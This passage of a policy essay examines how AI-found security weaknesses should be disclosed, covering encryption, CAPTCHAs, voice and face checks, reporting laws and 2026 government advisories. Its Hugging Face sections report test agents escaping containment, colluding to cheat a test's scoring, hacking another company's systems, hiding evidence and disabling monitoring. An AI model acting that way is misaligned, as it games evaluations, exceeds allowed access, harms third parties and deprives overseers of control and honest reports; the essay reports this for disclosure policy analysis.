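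The weakest part of the rule is *z*. People can track how large quantum computers are getting, even as estimates of the size required keep falling, but a mathematical attack may come without warning. The slides define *z* as the time until a large quantum computer "or any other relevant advance", which covers such an attack.

Once a laboratory has a practical attack, *z* is only the time until the attack leaks or someone else finds it. That could be months, and almost every user will fail Mosca's test, so the test no longer helps the laboratory identify which users need to move. The laboratory can still use the secrecy period to help decide who should move first, since a hospital or an intelligence agency has more to lose from stored data than a shop whose card numbers expire in three years.

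Keeping the method secret also helps people who have already switched to replacement encryption. Attackers still have their old messages, and the longer the attack stays unpublished, the fewer of those messages will still be sensitive when attackers can read them. This is a reason to withhold an attack on encryption for longer than an attack on signatures, though the finder can't assume that nobody else will discover it.

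### CAPTCHAs, voices and faces

The method behind an identity check can also fail. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to admit people and block programs, such as a grid of photographs in which the user picks out the traffic lights. In 2024, Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich built a program specifically to solve image puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA v2, and it solved every one it encountered. They also found that the service relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide who was human. In July 2025, OpenAI's general-purpose ChatGPT agent was clicking through "verify you are human" boxes from the internet company Cloudflare during ordinary tasks for users.

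CAPTCHAs are easier to change than ciphers because a few suppliers run them for a very large number of websites. A finder can tell those suppliers privately, and they can change the test without any work by the websites. A lasting replacement is hard to find, since a good model can probably solve any puzzle that most people can. Suppliers can look at behaviour or ask for proof from a trusted device instead, but these options collect more information about users or exclude people without the right device. Many sites would do better to limit what a visitor can do after passing the test, for example by capping accounts or purchases.

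Some banks recognise telephone customers by their voices. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account using his date of birth and an AI copy of his voice. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference held by the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks, that it was crazy for financial institutions to still accept a voiceprint as authority to move large sums. But his remark didn't specify what any particular bank should switch off, or by when.

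Banks can act on this much faster than they could replace a cipher. Most already have other checks, such as confirmation in the bank's app, and can stop approving payments by voice alone while they decide what else to change. There is little reason to keep the general weakness secret, because criminals can buy voice-copying tools. But someone who finds a method that defeats one supplier's fake-voice detector should report it privately to that supplier.

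Face checks need more care because a finder who advises every bank to drop them at once could lock honest people out. Banks and other services use these checks to open accounts remotely, often by asking the customer to turn their head or blink in front of a camera. An attacker may be able to replace the camera's picture with a generated one, so the supplier has to protect the camera feed as well as improve its detection of fakes. A bank can read the chip in a passport or see the customer in person instead, but these alternatives are slower and some customers can't use them.

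For voice and face checks, the equivalent of stored data is the years of recordings that many people have online. Once copying a voice or face becomes easy, attackers can use those old recordings. Collecting a fresh sample from each customer doesn't repair the check, because people can't change their voice or face as they would a password.

### A procedure without a vendor

HAWK and these identity checks suggest an order of work for a finder who has confirmed that a method has failed.

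1. **Name the users.** The finder should list who relies on the safeguard, what it protects, and who can change it. For HAWK the list of users was empty. For an obscure cipher in industrial equipment it may be impossible to complete, and the finder will have to make a public announcement sooner because there is no other way to reach the owners. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* quotes Ellen Boehm of the security company Keyfactor, who urges organisations to find out where they use cryptography. Those that have done so can respond much faster.

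2. **Confirm that a replacement exists.** It should not share the weakness, and the finder should try the same attack, and the same model, on it. Straznickas and Weis explain in their paper why their attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related signature scheme. If there is no replacement, larger keys or an extra check may buy time while specialists work on one.

3. **Brief the largest operators.** A few makers of browsers, operating systems and cloud services can protect most users with their own updates. With the same 1% risk for each, telling 10 organisations gives a 10% chance of a leak, compared with 63% for 100. They need to know what to replace and how urgent it is, but only those who will check the finding need the full attack.

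4. **Publish the advice to move before the method.** The advice should name the safeguard, the replacement and a date for the change. It will also tell attackers where to look, so the large operators should be ready to switch on the day it appears.

Outsiders will be reluctant to pay for a migration on a laboratory's word alone, so the finder should support the advice by passing a test that a sceptic has set or by getting a statement from trusted reviewers. If the weakness is in an older public-key method, the finder can urge people to finish the current move to post-quantum methods early without revealing that it has found anything new, although people may ignore this advice because they have heard it before.

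The finder still has to decide when to publish the method. Anthropic published its method on the same day as its announcement, which was right for a scheme nobody used. For a cipher in use, it is reasonable to publish after the large operators have replaced it, or as soon as someone else publishes a similar attack. The finder should also set a date to review the decision. Without one, operators could keep asking for more time, as software vendors did before Project Zero introduced its deadlines.

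## Reporting to governments and to those affected

If a laboratory discovers that a model can break into many kinds of system on demand, banks, hospitals, power companies and government departments may all be exposed. Writing to one maintainer or standards body won't be enough, and the laboratory won't know whom to call at most of the affected organisations. A government has agencies that already work with each of these sectors. It can also order some organisations to act, whereas a laboratory can only advise them.

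Rivals may also soon have the same capability. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' hacking ability soon. A government can ask every developer whether its models can do the same thing. Developers find it harder to ask each other, because they worry about leaking trade secrets and breaking competition law. Anthropic has committed to sharing what it learns about disclosure with governments and other laboratories, but its statement doesn't include a deadline or specify an agency.

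### The 2024 proposal

In June 2024 a group of policy researchers proposed a system for such reports, called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, after interviewing 66 experts. They took their definition of a dual-use capability from a 2023 US executive order, which described performance high enough to pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's examples was a model that can automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.

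The system would work like this:

1. A finder reports the capability to the developer and to a coordinator inside the US government. The finder could be the developer itself, a contractor that tests its models, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The coordinator sorts the reports. Its staff check that each is in the right category, such as hacking or biological weapons, and send it to the agency that leads on that risk.
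3. The lead agency verifies the result, using the government's own capacity to test models. For hacking, this would be CISA.
4. The agency brings in a standing group of other agencies, AI companies and outside specialists. The most dangerous cases go up to the president and the National Security Council.
5. These "defenders" prepare before the public finds out. The developer might tighten security around the model, for example, and help agencies use it to find and repair flaws in critical systems.

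Congress would require developers of the most powerful models to report, and would protect whistleblowers who report on their own. The researchers estimated that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies.

The plan depends on attackers not knowing about the capability or not having a model with it. In the researchers' example, a hostile state builds a similar model a year after the report, and by then American operators have fixed the major flaws. That now looks optimistic, because rivals may be only months behind, and by November 2026 maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A few months' warning would still help, but defenders would have to choose which systems to protect first.

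Many of the experts also complained that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies unsure of what counts might report very little, or they might report everything to avoid liability, which would overwhelm the coordinator. Several experts warned that a system built around sudden jumps in ability would miss danger that builds in small steps.

The researchers wanted a deadline but didn't propose one. They pointed to US rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident and federal agencies one hour. Those deadlines run from the discovery of an incident. A developer's discovery of a capability is harder to date, because the evidence may build up over several weeks of tests.

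### Which parts exist

The United States now has people who can find and verify dangerous capabilities, but no public body has a clear duty to receive reports and pass them on. The 2023 executive order required developers to send some test results to the Commerce Department, and the 2024 proposal treated this requirement as a starting point. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the industry's main point of contact for government testing. It examines models under voluntary agreements for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It can therefore verify a finding, but it can't make a developer submit a model or make a power company repair its systems.

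The UK AI Security Institute has a similar role and is not a regulator either. In its first statement on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complex cyber operations. OpenAI concluded from the break-in that these abilities also worked on real systems. The institute's test had correctly identified the danger, but no one is obliged to prepare for the dangers its tests identify.

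Another executive order, in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to the legal site Lawfare, the order disclaims any licensing requirement, though the government soon forced one developer to withdraw two models. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell who sees the results or who would warn those affected, such as a hospital. The 30-day window also starts too late for some findings. The main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

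The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could notice a capability that a company had missed or played down, but none of these dated commitments includes reporting a capability to anyone.

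### What the law requires

Four laws could require an AI developer, or a company whose product has a flaw, to report. The table also includes deadlines from the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, because a developer can follow the code to show that it complies with the EU AI Act.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Does it cover a capability found in testing? |
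|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a public authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Generally no |
| California's SB 53 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models | The same office | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
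| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Generally no |
| EU AI Act | A model reaches, or will reach, the level of "high-impact capabilities" | European Commission | Two weeks | Only as a sign of general ability |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | No |
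| EU code of practice | The release of a model that poses systemic risk | AI Office | A report on the model's risks, normally by the release date | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Attackers are using a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 | No |

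SB 53's quarterly summary comes closest to the 2024 proposal, but it covers only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that can find thousands of ordinary flaws might not meet that threshold. If it did, up to three months could pass before the state heard about it, and the developer would write the summary.

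SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

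New York's legislature originally passed a broader bill, which would have covered a model that acted on its own in a way that gave clear evidence of increased risk, even if nobody was harmed. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the definition close to California's, so New York's main advantage is now its shorter deadline.

The EU's two-week notice usually depends on how much computing power the developer used to train the model, rather than on how the model performed in tests. The report required by the code is more useful because it includes the developer's evaluation results. But it is due around the time of release, and a developer may never have to file one for a model it uses only internally.

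The Cyber Resilience Act puts its duty on the company that sells the vulnerable product, so a laboratory that finds a flaw and reports it privately doesn't trigger the 24-hour warning. The Act is also the only one of the four laws that requires a company to tell affected users. California's office can pass incident reports to other parts of government, but SB 53 doesn't require the office or the developer to inform the victims.

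### When the recipient also exploits flaws

While the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that the 24-hour reporting rule would give governments a running list of unpatched flaws. They warned that spies could steal the list and that governments could use it for surveillance. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later found that the ministry's system shared reports with China's main civilian intelligence agency.

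American intelligence agencies and police also use unpublished flaws. The US government decides which ones to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the competing interests of its agencies). Under the White House's November 2017 charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw sends it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) and recommends disclosing or keeping it. Other agencies have five business days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board votes. The board includes the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security as well as the CIA and the Pentagon. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the board decides to keep it, it reviews the decision at least once a year.

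The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether a patch would reach users. It weighs these against how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or police work and whether agencies could get the same information another way. It also considers the damage to American companies and alliances if the decision became known.

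Supporters of keeping some flaws secret argue that agencies can't reach certain targets any other way, and that breaking into one suspect's phone is better than weakening encryption for everyone. They add that other countries won't disclose the flaws they hold just because the United States does. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure is a poor measure of the risk from the undisclosed flaws, because it gives a trivial flaw the same weight as one in every copy of Windows.

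Critics of the US government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose cite a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years before it lost control of the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. Many organisations still hadn't installed the patch in May, when the WannaCry worm used the exploit to disrupt British hospitals and many other organisations. Critics also object that the NSA runs the secretariat for the process despite its interest in the outcome, and that agreements with contractors or foreign partners can prevent disclosure. Outsiders can't easily check how well the process works. A government report for the 2023 financial year gave the number of flaws disclosed, 39, but not the number kept secret.

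Much of this argument depends on how often others find the same flaw. At the RAND Corporation's rate of 5.7% a year, there is a 25% chance that someone else will find a flaw the government keeps secret for five years. At 15% a year, the low end of Herr and colleagues' estimate, the chance is 56%. If AI raises the rate, keeping flaws secret becomes more dangerous. An agency with a capable model also has less need to keep flaws secret, because it can find new ones to replace those it discloses. Both effects favour disclosing more flaws.

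Telling the maintainer about an ordinary software flaw before the government, or at the same time, makes an agency much less likely to keep the flaw secret. The agency gains little from secrecy once someone is repairing the flaw. This doesn't work for an AI capability, because there is no maintainer to tell. The charter also doesn't cover capabilities. If an agency used early access to a model to find new flaws, it would have to put each flaw through the process, but not its decision to use the model for attacks.

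It is therefore better to send a capability report to an agency with no role in spying. The 2024 proposal required an impartial coordinator and considered four possible hosts in the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, none of them an intelligence agency. The coordinator might still need the NSA's expertise, especially on encryption, where the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. The coordinator could ask the NSA to check a result without letting the agency decide whether to warn the public.

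### Who learned about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The case shows who finds out about such a break-in, and how quickly, when no reporting law clearly applies.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement, and told the public on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At that point it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who was running it. It advised all its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, because it was still working out whose data the agents had reached.

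OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public by the end of 21 July, so most of the delay came from failing to notice the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had also seen agents get forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand how serious this was.

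OpenAI's models accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners. The account holders would then have to hear about it from those services. OpenAI also told another company about the flaws its models had found in that company's software.

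It is less clear what OpenAI told governments. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, without naming them or giving dates. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. Their letter cites Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware, which suggests that the states relied at least partly on the press for information.

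KQED concludes that SB 53 didn't require a report, because nobody was killed or injured and the law excludes this kind of safety test. The second reason is less certain, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking. During the test, some agents also tried to hide evidence of their cheating. A regulator could argue that this was the fourth kind of incident, but would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

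New York's law and the reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act were not yet in force. Under the EU's code, a five-day deadline starting on 20 July would have expired on 25 July. It is doubtful whether the code applied, because the model responsible for most of the attack was for internal use only, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A shorter deadline would have made little difference in any of these places, because the deadline begins only when a company knows what has happened.

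### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had helped one another cheat on the test and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason the agents gave was that they wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring.

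This was much more access than outsiders usually get, and the investigators took no payment. But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the inquiry covered only 7 to 13 July, while the agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings lists other subjects that the agreement excluded, including the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. The report is therefore good evidence of why the agents acted as they did, but it can't confirm that OpenAI found everyone affected, which a victim or a regulator would most want to know.

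According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked AI companies to log every incident of this kind and investigate the worst ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct the investigations or at least review the results. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. KQED found in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their controls, so the lack of a disclosure from a company is poor evidence that it has had no incidents.

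### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's general law against unfair and deceptive business practices and on public nuisance law, which deals with harm to the community as a whole. Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

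The complaint's most important allegation for disclosure, as reported by Xinhua, is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has ruled on the claim, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. If the figures are right, the public heard about roughly a third of the incidents at most, and the state learned the full number only after it began investigating.

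The suit seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The court could count violations in different ways, but if it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. OpenAI has more to lose from the other demands, which include a court order to change its practices and the surrender of any profits from them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him on the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the incident. Bonta uses some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

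Other laboratories could decide that publishing less is safer. But a company can mislead people by disclosing some incidents and not others, so protecting every voluntary disclosure from lawsuits would be a mistake. A better rule would require all large developers to report the same kinds of incident, including those in which nobody is hurt. It would also prevent the state from penalising a company just for filing a prompt and accurate report, but the company would still be liable for the damage its models did and for anything it hid.

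## The encryption weaknesses reported to the US government in 2026

While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government. In December the government warned the public and urged organisations to replace the encryption, but didn't name the methods at risk. Unlike HAWK, which had no users when Anthropic published its attack, this encryption is in daily use.

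### The private reports and the reported pause

Neither company has said exactly when it made its discoveries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, reports that private talks between the laboratories and the Trump administration began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

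VandeHei writes that the administration then asked the laboratories to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, says that all three paused at the NSA's request. It cites two unnamed sources, one of whom said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. Both said that Google had almost stopped its research in November.

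On 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes the report's list of sensitive fields. The list includes factoring large numbers, which would break RSA; computing discrete logarithms, which would break elliptic-curve cryptography; lattice problems, whose difficulty protects the main post-quantum standards; and Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem into which many others can be translated. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

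The NSA did not respond to Reuters, but Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency disputed having asked for a pause. The evidence for a request is still fairly strong, because Reuters, Axios and The New York Times have all reported one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such sensitive work and "who sees what when". But the sources for the request are unnamed, and the companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the NSA has "shut down" the research, a stronger claim than Reuters made.

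### The lattice results of 30 November

On the day of The Information's report, Anthropic published a different finding, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. NIST's ML-KEM standard for agreeing on encryption keys and its ML-DSA standard for signatures both depend on lattices. The attack needs a quantum computer. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) calls it "galactic", meaning that it beats rival algorithms only on problems far larger than anyone uses.

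Before publishing, Anthropic showed the work to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the company as saying that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The outside cryptographers agreed that the attack did not threaten cryptography in use.

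This was an ordinary disclosure, and Anthropic could publish everything because nobody can run the attack. But the timing caused trouble two days later, when the government told organisations to speed up their move to the same lattice standards.

### The statements of 2 to 5 December

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which include those that hold classified information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its reasons were that quantum computers were a known danger and that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries that affected encryption already in use. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) An accompanying advisory explained what to look for and what to install.

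In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed the disclosures but said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies then backed the call to migrate as soon as possible. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

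Late on 3 December, NIST added a short statement in which it said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards. Soghoian points out that this reassurance seems to refer to Anthropic's published lattice work, so readers can learn little from it about the secret findings.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement. The companies said the weaknesses were mathematical, had always existed, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

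By 7 December, the public had these official answers:

| Question | Official answer |
|---|---|
| Do the weaknesses exist? | Yes. Two companies found weaknesses separately. |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Withheld |
| How much would an attack cost? | Withheld, apart from assurances that there is no immediate threat |
| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
| How did the models find them? | Withheld |
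| When did the companies find them? | "In recent months", with the exact dates withheld |
| What should organisations do? | Move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible |

### What the advisory gave away

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go language's cryptography library, published an answer to the second question on the day of the advisory. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He inferred this from the NSA's wording, and neither the government nor the laboratories had confirmed it by 7 December.

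Valsorda reasoned as follows:

1. The news came from AI companies, and nobody had announced a large advance in quantum computers. The attack therefore probably runs on ordinary computers.
2. The NSA told organisations to check for particular methods. Its examples included every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. They therefore covered P-256, a curve used across much of the web, and Curve25519, which many messaging apps use.
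3. The examples also included pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about the same size as P-256.
4. The examples did not include RSA. The NSA accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys, or P-384, as a temporary substitute where post-quantum methods weren't yet available.

An attack could plausibly break one curve and leave a larger one secure. With the best published method, an attacker needs about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to break a 256-bit curve and 2<sup>192</sup> to break P-384. If a new attack reduced both exponents by a third, breaking the 256-bit curve would take about 2<sup>85</sup> steps, but breaking P-384 would still take about 2<sup>128</sup>, as many as the 256-bit curve requires with the published method.

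The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier, so its absence was weak evidence of a new break. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, similarly argues that leaving out Curve25519 doesn't mean it is insecure, because the NSA typically recommends one algorithm from each family. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance never describes the listed methods as broken or weakened. An official could have produced much the same examples by copying what the old list excluded.

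That explanation fits less well with a footnote in which the NSA accepted that some old systems may still need RSA with 2,048-bit keys. Those keys are also too short for the old approved list, and cryptographers normally rate them as slightly weaker than P-256, yet the NSA made no exception for P-256. It might have made the RSA exception because some old equipment can't handle longer keys, but the difference in treatment does favour Valsorda's reading.

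Two more clues appeared on 3 December. The Chrome security team announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" for attacks that may be far from practical. Google had been in the private talks, so Chrome's decision may reflect inside knowledge, though its engineers could also have been following the NSA's guidance. Schneier's source may have been repeating speculation that was already circulating.

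Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. He may have known more than Valsorda, or he may have been giving advice that would be safe whether or not RSA was affected. Wang, citing the Financial Times, reports that the discovery does not affect RSA.

The clues make 256-bit curves the most likely target. By 5 December, Cook (2026) was already discussing, in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, how strong such a curve would be if the rumours were true. Google's quantum circuits had stayed secret for about two months after the company published its zero-knowledge proof. In this case, the probable target became public less than a day after the NSA's warning, although the method did not.

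### The cost of mixed messages

The NSA warned of a "significant threat", while the same agency and two others denied an "immediate and widespread" one. These statements are compatible. The warning was addressed to the owners of classified systems and described the new discoveries combined with the known danger from quantum computers. These owners must protect secrets for decades, so by Mosca's rule they may need to migrate long before anyone can carry out an attack. The denial was for the general public, and Valsorda suggests that it could describe an attack that is barely practical and that only a few rich organisations could afford.

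Readers could not have known this, because neither statement included the cost of an attack. Even a rough range would have helped a bank judge whether it had weeks or years to respond.

The lattice results added to the confusion. On Monday, Anthropic announced that it was less confident in the mathematics of the new standards, and on Wednesday the NSA urged everyone to adopt them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's push to Anthropic's lattice research. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the warning referred to that research. A careful reader could have concluded that the NSA was urging people to adopt encryption that was already failing. The companies didn't publicly rule out a connection until Saturday.

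On 3 December, British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting encryption in use but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already asked organisations with sensitive data to move faster, but recommended a "measured approach". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

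Investors reacted at once. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low by 3 December, according to Constantin, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Four bitcoin wallets, inactive for almost 17 years, each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, safer kinds of address within hours of the warning.

Mixed messages explain only part of the fall in Bitcoin's price. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so even a clear announcement that such curves were weak would have lowered the price, perhaps by more. The confusion probably did more harm to people who had to decide how fast to upgrade. Soghoian fears a repeat of the Y2K upgrade, the worldwide effort to fix date errors before the year 2000, without the years of planning and testing. A hasty migration costs more and can take important systems offline.

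On 5 December the administration and the companies coordinated their messages. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official as saying, "Bank accounts are not being drained." The White House circulated the companies' joint statement with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who praised their cooperation. If the companies had published their statement on 2 December, they would have prevented much of the confusion over lattices.

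### Whether to restrict the research

According to Reuters, the NSA has proposed rules for any work that continues. People in the AI industry would need US government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply.

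Officials have a serious reason for wanting controls. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. A spy can copy a written attack in minutes, but if the laboratory never develops one, the spy has to steal the model and pay for the computing power to do the research.

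The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing legitimate research. In the companies' summary of her argument, a slowdown won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think controls would hurt national security. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

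The two laboratories' findings support this side, because if two companies working separately found weaknesses within months of each other, a third could soon do the same. The evidence would be much stronger if both had found the same weakness, but the companies haven't said whether they did. They do point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

The United States has tried to control cryptography before. In the 1980s the NSA sought a standing committee to review academic papers before publication. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. An engineer, Phil Karn, could export a printed book of encryption code but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. The government relaxed the rules in 2000. Controls might work better now because only a few companies have the most capable models and the computing power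 to run them at length, but that advantage will last only until other developers catch up.

A pause also has a drawback, even if the fear of theft is justified. Organisations are about to depend on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the best way to learn whether those standards are sound is to attack them. Valsorda took some comfort from Anthropic's theoretical lattice attack, since it suggested that the laboratories were examining the new standards and had found nothing worse. OpenAI's reported instruction also covers lattice problems, and if every leading laboratory stops looking for attacks, the lack of new ones will no longer be reassuring.

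The risk of theft is therefore a good argument for isolating the research and limiting who can read the results, but a weaker argument for stopping all of it. A sensible compromise would let small, well-protected teams keep testing the replacement standards and restrict work that would turn a known weakness in current encryption into a cheap, practical attack.

### Private knowledge and public trust

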